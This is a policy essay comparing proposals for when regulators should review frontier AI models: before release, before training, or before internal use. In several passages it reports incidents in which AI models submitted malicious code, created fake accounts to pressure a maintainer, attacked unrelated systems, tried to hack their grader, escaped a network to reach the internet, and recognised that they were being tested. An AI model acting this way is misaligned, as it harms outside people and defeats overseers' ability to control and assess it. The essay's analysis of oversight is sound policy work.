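In June 2026, OpenAI proposed making review before release mandatory. Under its blueprint for a federal law, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards, then recommend changes. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, but it could release the model even if CAISI advised against it.

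A law would also set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, equipment or time, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that this rule makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest.

Suppose, for example, that the limit is 60 days, each evaluation takes 45 days and CAISI can run two at once. If three developers submit models on the same day, CAISI can't start the third evaluation until day 45. On day 60, the third developer can release its model after only 15 days of testing, a third of the planned work. Nobody has broken the rule, and the developer may have done nothing to cause the delay. But a developer that expected bad results would have a reason to submit its model when CAISI was overloaded.

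Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic release with a limited extension. In the example, a 30-day extension would let CAISI finish the third evaluation on day 90. But an extension can't fix a permanent shortage of evaluation capacity. If developers submit 20 models a year and CAISI can evaluate only 16, automatic release will let four models out each year without a completed evaluation. If models have to wait, the queue will grow by four a year.

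The default also determines who suffers from a shortage of evaluators. The public bears the risk of an untested model if release is automatic, while developers lose sales if models have to wait, which gives them a reason to lobby for a better-funded evaluator. Making models wait seems preferable for the most dangerous ones, but it would also let a government stop a release by underfunding the evaluator.

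CAISI may be short of money in any case. Khan reports that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for it. Running tests is fairly cheap compared with training a model, but CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for expert staff and would need secure computers for classified work. Evaluators also have no agreed way to measure some of the risks in OpenAI's blueprint, such as a model escaping its developer's control. If they have to meet a deadline before such tests exist, they will probably put together a test quickly or not test for those risks at all.

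OpenAI's reason for denying CAISI a veto deserves some weight. The company's blueprint warns against "a single institutional gatekeeper" and leaves developers responsible for their own decisions. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to keep one government censor from standing between a company and its users. Publishing CAISI's findings would put some pressure on developers, and they could still be liable for severe harm. But liability can't undo a catastrophe, and it matters little to a company that the catastrophe has bankrupted.

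### Anthropic's framework

Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published its proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would let the government "block or deter" the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Under the proposal, fines would be tied to a developer's worldwide revenue and would rise for repeated violations. Anthropic had supported the state disclosure laws but concluded that transparency alone was no longer enough.

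The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer also has more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. They would address biological and cyber risks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research.

Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), developers would test their models, show how they had reduced the risks, and answer to an agency with authority to act on the results. At least one independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would instead run its own evaluation.

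Anthropic's summary includes no deadline for the evaluator and no rule for what happens if the review is unfinished when the developer wants to release the model. That omission matters more here than it would in a disclosure law. An unfinished review would block release if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but not if the agency has to prove that it is dangerous. Anthropic also suggests that governments could begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it as evaluators gain experience, so the first version of such a law might not include a veto.

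### H.R. 9925: regular inspections and an emergency brake

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored with four other House members. The House sent it to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes heavier duties on larger developers.

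| Developer of a covered model | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish a risk framework and hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessments |

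The first duty resembles California's and has the same weakness, because the developer can release the report and the model at the same time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) demands more of the evaluator than Illinois does of its auditors. The evaluator must judge whether the developer's safety practices are good enough and whether the developer follows them. The evaluation also covers the developer's internal use of models.

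But no outside evaluation has to come before a release. The evaluator reports at least once every six months. If it reports on January 10 and the developer releases a new model on February 1, the next regular report may not come until July 10, more than five months after the release. The evaluator must report sooner if it decides that its earlier conclusion no longer holds. Commerce Department officials can also order an extra assessment at any time, but both safeguards depend on someone noticing that the new model is different enough to matter.

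The bill's strongest power would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

A provisional order could last up to 45 days and would need only a preliminary finding. The secretary could follow it with a 90-day order, renewable as often as new findings justified. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison. An order would also normally cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, which would address some of the distillation that compute thresholds miss.

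But if officials do nothing, the model stays on the market, a default like the one for Los Angeles's free camera pilot. The commerce secretary can act without a vote, but only with reason to believe that the danger is imminent. If the model has not been tested, officials may have no such reason, however dangerous it is.

The bill would also make an emergency order the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could get a hearing and challenge a final order in court. These protections may be one of the bill's main attractions for companies that worry about informal licensing.

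Khan warned that Congress might override state laws before a federal system was ready, and H.R. 9925 could do this. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as risk disclosure and outside audits. That ban has no delayed start date, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, California might be unable to enforce its own framework rule during 2027, while the federal rule would not begin until 2028. The word "new" may allow an argument that existing state laws survive, which courts would probably have to settle.

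The independent evaluations could take even longer. The government would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable license to hire an evaluator. If officials issued that license on June 30, 2027, a developer could wait until June 30, 2028. Khan doubts that private evaluators are necessary while there are only about five frontier developers, because government staff could assess so few companies directly. Direct assessment would also keep companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators, though the government would face the same shortage of experts.

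### The Senate draft and the AI Threat Prevention Act

Senators discussed a bill that would go further than H.R. 9925 in controlling the release of models. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would let the government block the release of the most advanced models if it judged them unsafe. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. They would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

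The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that the senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could ask for proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Such a power would have no fixed trigger, because review would begin only when the secretary asked. By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

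The nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a stricter proposal on December 4. The summary of its *AI Threat Prevention Act* calls for independent safety testing before developers use or deploy dangerous systems, and for an outright ban on the most dangerous ones. If testing must be finished before use, a model should stay on hold until then. But the summary doesn't name an evaluator or a time limit, and an open-ended hold would give whoever ran the tests great power over developers.

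| Measure | What triggers outside review | Evaluator | Time limit | If testing is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A developer volunteers before release to partners | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days | Developer may release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Planned public release | CAISI | A period set by law | Developer may release |
| Anthropic's framework | Size of model and developer | Independent evaluator | None in its summary | No rule in its summary |
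| H.R. 9925 | Six-monthly schedule, or a change in risk | Licensed private evaluator | No limit tied to release | Developer may release unless officials issue an emergency order |
| Senate draft | Planned release of the most advanced models | In dispute | None reported | No rule reported |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Planned use or deployment | Independent testers | None in its summary | Model presumably waits |

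The two measures that clearly set a time limit for review both allow the model to be released once the limit expires. The proposals that might delay a release don't yet specify how long the delay could last.

### Why choose release

Just before release, an evaluator can test whether the safeguards hold by trying to get dangerous instructions out of the finished product customers will use. Reviewers can learn something from a partly trained model, but the developer may still change it substantially, and its safeguards may not exist yet.

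Release is also fairly easy to recognize, because a company can't sell a model to the public in secret, whereas an official may not know that it has started using one internally. Delaying a release is simpler than reversing one because customers haven't yet built products that depend on the model. That dependence is Collingridge's problem of entrenchment. A review just before release comes after much of the uncertainty has gone but before the public starts to rely on the technology.

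By then, however, the developer already depends on the model. It has paid for the training and may have promised the product to investors. Officials who then find a serious problem have to ask the company to give up income it is counting on, much as Denver's officials had to consider removing cameras that police were already using. Evaluators can reduce this pressure by discussing the tests with the developer months earlier. The executive order allows this, since a developer can ask about a model still under development.

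A developer may also release a model in stages. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but said it was too dangerous to release publicly. If a law requires review only before public release, a company could give such a model to hundreds of business customers before any review. H.R. 9925 avoids this by counting any release to a third party, unless the third party is mainly helping to develop or evaluate the model. The period set by the executive order also starts before the release to partners. Starting then is probably better for cyber risks, because one partner with poor security could let a dangerous model leak.

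### The cost of waiting

The length of the review matters more for companies that release models often. A developer with four covered releases a year would spend 56 days in review if each review took 14 days, 120 days if each took 30, and 360 days if each took 90. Some of this time would overlap with the developer's own testing, so the delay would be shorter. A law could exempt minor updates, as OpenAI proposes, if it set clear rules for when a new version needs another evaluation.

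Delay can harm the public as well as the company. According to Anthropic, an early version of Mythos found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. While defenders wait for such a model, they can't use it to find and repair those flaws. But attackers could use the same model to exploit them. Giving trusted defenders access first, as the executive order proposes, is a sensible way to reduce the harm from delay without releasing the model to everyone.

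### Secret rules and large companies

Officials have good reasons to keep the contents of a cyber test secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape the review. Publishing the test might also reveal what the government knows about weaknesses in important systems. Neither reason seems to justify hiding the rest of the framework, such as how a developer applies, how long each step takes and who can see the model. Cities with surveillance ordinances publish this kind of information before a council votes.

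Secrecy also favors companies that already know the rules. The White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its August discussions, according to Stan. A large company that has seen the framework can plan a launch around it, but a small one may have to ask whether its model is covered and could lose weeks finding out.

Even a published rule can favor large companies, since they can more easily afford lawyers, audits and a month without sales. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. H.R. 9925 handles this better than the executive order because it limits the costly evaluations to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. But a smaller developer could then build an equally dangerous model without an outside evaluation. Free government testing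 of such models would protect the public, provided the government had enough evaluators.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights (its parameters) so that anyone can download and run it. Researchers can then study the model closely, and small companies can adapt it without paying the developer for each use, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

This makes review before release especially important for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can respond to a problem by adding safeguards, limiting access or shutting the model down. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would let regulators order such measures when a threat arises. An order to the developer would not affect copies on other people's computers. Khan notes that incident reporting also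 works badly for open-weight models, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

H.R. 9925 lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that may require a new public report, even if the model is already on the market. But the bill lets the developer publish that report on the day it releases the weights, when an unfavorable finding would come too late to stop the first downloads.

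A law could therefore use a different default for each kind of release. If an evaluator missed its deadline for a model that the developer could withdraw after release, the developer could release it while testing continued. A developer that planned to publish the weights would have to wait for the evaluation, but the law would firmly limit extensions and let the developer go to court. This would place a heavier burden on open developers, many of them small, so it would be fair only if the government paid for the tests and evaluators tested those models first.

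A default that applies at release cannot protect against what a model does before release. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders to require independent evaluation before companies deploy advanced models internally as well as externally. The groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

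## Review before training and internal use

A model can do damage before its release. Thieves can copy its weights from the developer's computers. If it works as an agent, it can reach outside systems during testing. The developer can also use it to develop a stronger successor, which may be nearly ready by the time outsiders see the first model. People who worry about these dangers want review to begin before training, or at least before internal use, meaning the developer's own use of a model before release. One reason to wait until release is that customers can't misuse a model they don't have.

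Theft is the simplest of these dangers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company then met the third of the research organization RAND's five security levels. Companies at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the best state spies. Security has improved since. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though so many issues also means there was a lot to fix. Inspecting a developer's security is most useful before the developer has trained a model worth stealing.

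### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports that no harm resulted. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

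The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so we can't infer from the incident how often the version customers use would do this. The institute's replays of the scenario are more informative: telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behavior harder to interpret.

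The incident complicates the case for earlier review because it happened during a review. But it shows that outsiders can be exposed to a model without buying or using it, and that evaluators need to contain a model as carefully as its developer does.

Two incidents at OpenAI are closer to the usual worry about developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes one in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, concedes that the economic damage was minimal but fears that more capable agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In the other incident, in September, an internal model used a network misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier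 AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Because the model was internal, a rule that began at release would not have applied to it.

### Faster research at Anthropic

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then help build still better ones. The best outside evidence on how far it has gone is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Using internal data that Anthropic provided, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It cautiously attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

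If progress has doubled in speed, as much changes during a 60-day review as used to change in 120 days. Reviewers who start at release may then be studying a model that the company has already surpassed.

The assessment has important limits, however. It covers only one company. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a way to check the answer, whereas much research consists of deciding what is worth trying. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help others accelerate, so readers cannot check the estimate. In a later METR study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

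METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone designing a trigger, because it suggests that a company's account of its internal use needs an outside check. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

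### Licensing and SB 1047

The idea of review before training is older than this evidence. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of models above a certain level of capability.

Belfield described a gradual route to something similar. Developers would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do for their plants. It would cover the model's expected abilities, the developer's security and its plans for testing. Eventually each run might need regulators' approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do. Governments could enforce the system by denying advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

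California came closest to passing a law that gave developers duties before they train a model. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before starting, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol. The bill would also have barred a developer from using a model for anything beyond training and evaluating it, even internally, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable a catastrophe.

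SB 1047 would have imposed duties on developers before training, but it would not have required a review at that stage. Developers would not have needed the state's permission to train a model, and outside audits were to be annual.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. His objections concerned the bill's scope more than its timing. Still, SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies on disclosure, including the regular summaries of risks from internal use.

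### Amodei's five principles

Amodei returned to early review in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

Under Amodei's proposal, developers would have to assess a model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would also examine frontier models. Officials could block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Parekh describes this combination of powers as close to a license to train. H.R. 9925, by contrast, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Amodei wants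 officials' decisions to follow a defined administrative process, which would be an improvement on the unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409.

Amodei's speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. During the wait, the developer's researchers could keep using the older model.

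A waiting period doesn't guarantee a review, and it presumably ends automatically unless officials extend it or block the model. The same default weakens OpenAI's June blueprint for testing before release. But the waiting period does give evaluators time to test a finished model before the company can use it to move ahead.

The last principle would block training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a developer for making its model safer. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls such thresholds safety gates and limits on computing power input limits, and argues that a lasting system would need both, as well as speed limits.

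In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers limits on computing power. He supports a government power to block models, but expects the judgments to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Leicht, however, thinks companies could game input limits like these fairly easily.

### Fourteen days and six weeks

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it immediately. The company also postponed its next model's pretraining (the main stage in which a model learns from text) from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were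 to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

Parekh describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, probably because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

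Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate what each step would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumptions that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The six-week postponement of training is estimated to delay dangerous capabilities much less, by two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay.

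Postponing a training run by six weeks may allow enough time to fix security problems that would be much more serious once the new weights existed. Delaying later models by two days is a poor reason to postpone the run, but slowing their arrival wasn't the main reason Anthropic gave.

### OpenAI's limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* hours after Amodei's essay appeared on November 30. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

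Review here begins when a model reaches a certain level of ability, whether that happens during training, during internal use or just before release. Parekh notes that OpenAI did not specify a role for government, a waiting period or a means of enforcement.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | What follows | Who could stop the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Start of training, then use or release | Security, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol | A court, if the state sued |
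| Amodei's risk assessments | Start of training or internal use | An assessment, with outside testing also required | The government |
| Amodei's waiting period | Completion of a much stronger model | No work on successors for 60 to 90 days | An agency could extend the wait |
| Anthropic's own wait | Completion of a model that advances the frontier | No work on successors for 14 days | Only Anthropic |
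| OpenAI's limits | Reaching an agreed level of ability | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Nobody named |

Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is too harsh if companies do agree on numbers. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, so competitors may need the government's help to reach an agreement.

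### How perplexity works

The number OpenAI has in mind is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist argued for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

To calculate it, testers show the model some text and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (Real models predict tokens instead of whole words.) They multiply the probabilities, take the nth root for a text of n words, and divide one by the result:

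Perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

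| Model | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Perplexity | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Stronger | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.69 |

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower loss is better. OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from about 2.5 to 2.1. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

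Perplexity has an advantage over a test of the finished product because a developer can measure it throughout pretraining. If companies agreed on a limit of 0.70, a developer could see its model approaching that limit and stop. Perplexity also reflects improvements in methods and data, which a count of computing operations misses. But companies can compare their figures only if they test on the same text and calculate perplexity the same way. The measure also gives little direct information about how a model compares with people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

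### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss reflects only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model receives rewards for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was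 more capable.

Developers could also game the measure. Kaplan argues that a company could, at almost no cost, change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. Because small differences in loss matter so much, a slight distortion could keep a model from reaching the threshold.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on pretraining loss could make the next generation of models more dangerous.

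These objections seem to rule out using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would add the model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Most of these measure a finished or nearly finished model, so they are more useful for a check before internal use than for deciding whether to start training.

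### Checkpoints during training

The most basic objection to review before training is that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, as Belfield grants. Regulators can use scaling laws to make a rough forecast, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), but Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 shows how much that forecast can miss once reinforcement learning begins.

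Before a model exists, a reviewer can still examine the developer's security, the isolation of its test computers and its plan for stopping the run. The incidents at OpenAI show why these safeguards matter. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers security requirements for training among the least controversial proposals. An early review limited to these safeguards would also give officials less reason to block a run because of speculation about the model's abilities.

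Tests at set stages can then replace the forecast with evidence. Belfield proposes independent evaluations throughout training. Officials can learn of a run through the EU's notification duty in time to arrange such tests, but the duty does not require the tests. Developers routinely save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, so evaluators can test a copy without stopping the run.

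Suppose a developer spreads its computing power evenly over a 100-day run and gives evaluators a copy of the model on day 50. If the tests take ten days, the model will have had 20% more training than the copy being tested by the time the results arrive. Pausing the run to wait for them would leave an expensive data center idle for ten days. It seems reasonable to let training continue during the early tests, provided that a bad result stops the run, and to require a wait only when a test result is close to a danger level agreed in advance.

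Checkpoints need to continue into reinforcement learning, because a test at the end of pretraining would miss much of the difference between GPT-4o and o1. A partly trained model may also fail at a task the finished one performs easily. And if models increasingly recognize tests, as the UK institute's replays suggest, good behavior at a checkpoint is weak evidence of safety. Evaluators would still need to examine the finished model before the company used it.

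### What counts as building a successor

Lawmakers who want to stop recursive self-improvement have to define it. Lorica asks whether it includes using a coding agent to improve a training system, or letting an agent run experiments and choose the best results. AI companies have done some version of this for years. Amodei places these activities on a spectrum that ends with models building their successors without human involvement or understanding. He suggests the waiting period as a practical way to set a limit.

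The wait avoids the need to define self-improvement as a whole, but someone still has to decide which work improves capabilities. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) wanted a definition that would hold up even if companies relabeled their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. They note that a rule could simply count everything an AI company does, but that this would discourage the safety research a slowdown is supposed to make time for. Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work preserves that research, but someone has to check that the work is what the company says it is.

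Lawmakers would also have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. Suppose a law set the line at five points on a scale like Anthropic's. A company could make five upgrades of three points each without ever having to wait, gaining 15 points in total, about the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last model that went through the wait, instead of the version just before it.

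### Seeing inside the company

Internal use is harder for officials to notice than a release. First use would also be a poor trigger for review, because employees have to run a new model to test it. SB 1047 made a better distinction, between evaluating a model and using it for other work. Testing face recognition on volunteers differs from using it to search for a real suspect in much the same way.

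To address secrecy, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators in the company with roughly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Anthropic has begun doing this with METR. These evaluators could see when a model moves from testing to research, so officials could learn of the change without the company reporting it.

During METR's assessment, its staff saw internal data and corrected the company's account, but they could not publish most of the evidence they considered strongest. A law could let evaluators give confidential details to a regulator, so that the public would not have to rely on the company's judgment about what to withhold. Leicht doubts that even embedded evaluators could follow what was happening if AI systems built new generations very quickly, which is a reason to require the wait before the evaluators fall behind.

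Access also doesn't determine who decides. Lorica doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough, and notes that before the financial crisis banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the ratings were often too high. He favors independent standards and testers with experience of how products fail. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a company can use a model for its own research. Ordinary customers' use may never show what a model would do with access to a developer's research tools and training systems, so releasing it first could expose the public to the model without answering that question.

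### The charge of regulatory capture

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping rules to serve its own interests. The criticism has some merit, because a slowdown could help a leading company keep its position. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Scientific American reported similar suspicions about an earlier Anthropic call for a pause.

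Some of the plan's details fit the accusation poorly. The rules would exempt companies far from the frontier. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company looking mainly for protection would more likely ask Congress to override state laws and limit its liability. Anthropic's own delay also hurts the company, though it is hard for outsiders to judge how much.

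China complicates the case for any American delay. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Lifland estimates that the proposed wait would use up about two months of that lead before AI research was fully automated. He thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slower development, and therefore an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one.

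Karpf and Sacks both distrust a company that proposes its own rules, but Karpf's doubts about self-regulation support giving the decisions to someone else. Congress could have a public agency, with its own budget and technical staff, choose the evaluators and set the thresholds. The agency would still need technical help from the companies, and its staff would have to be able to tell when that help was slanted.
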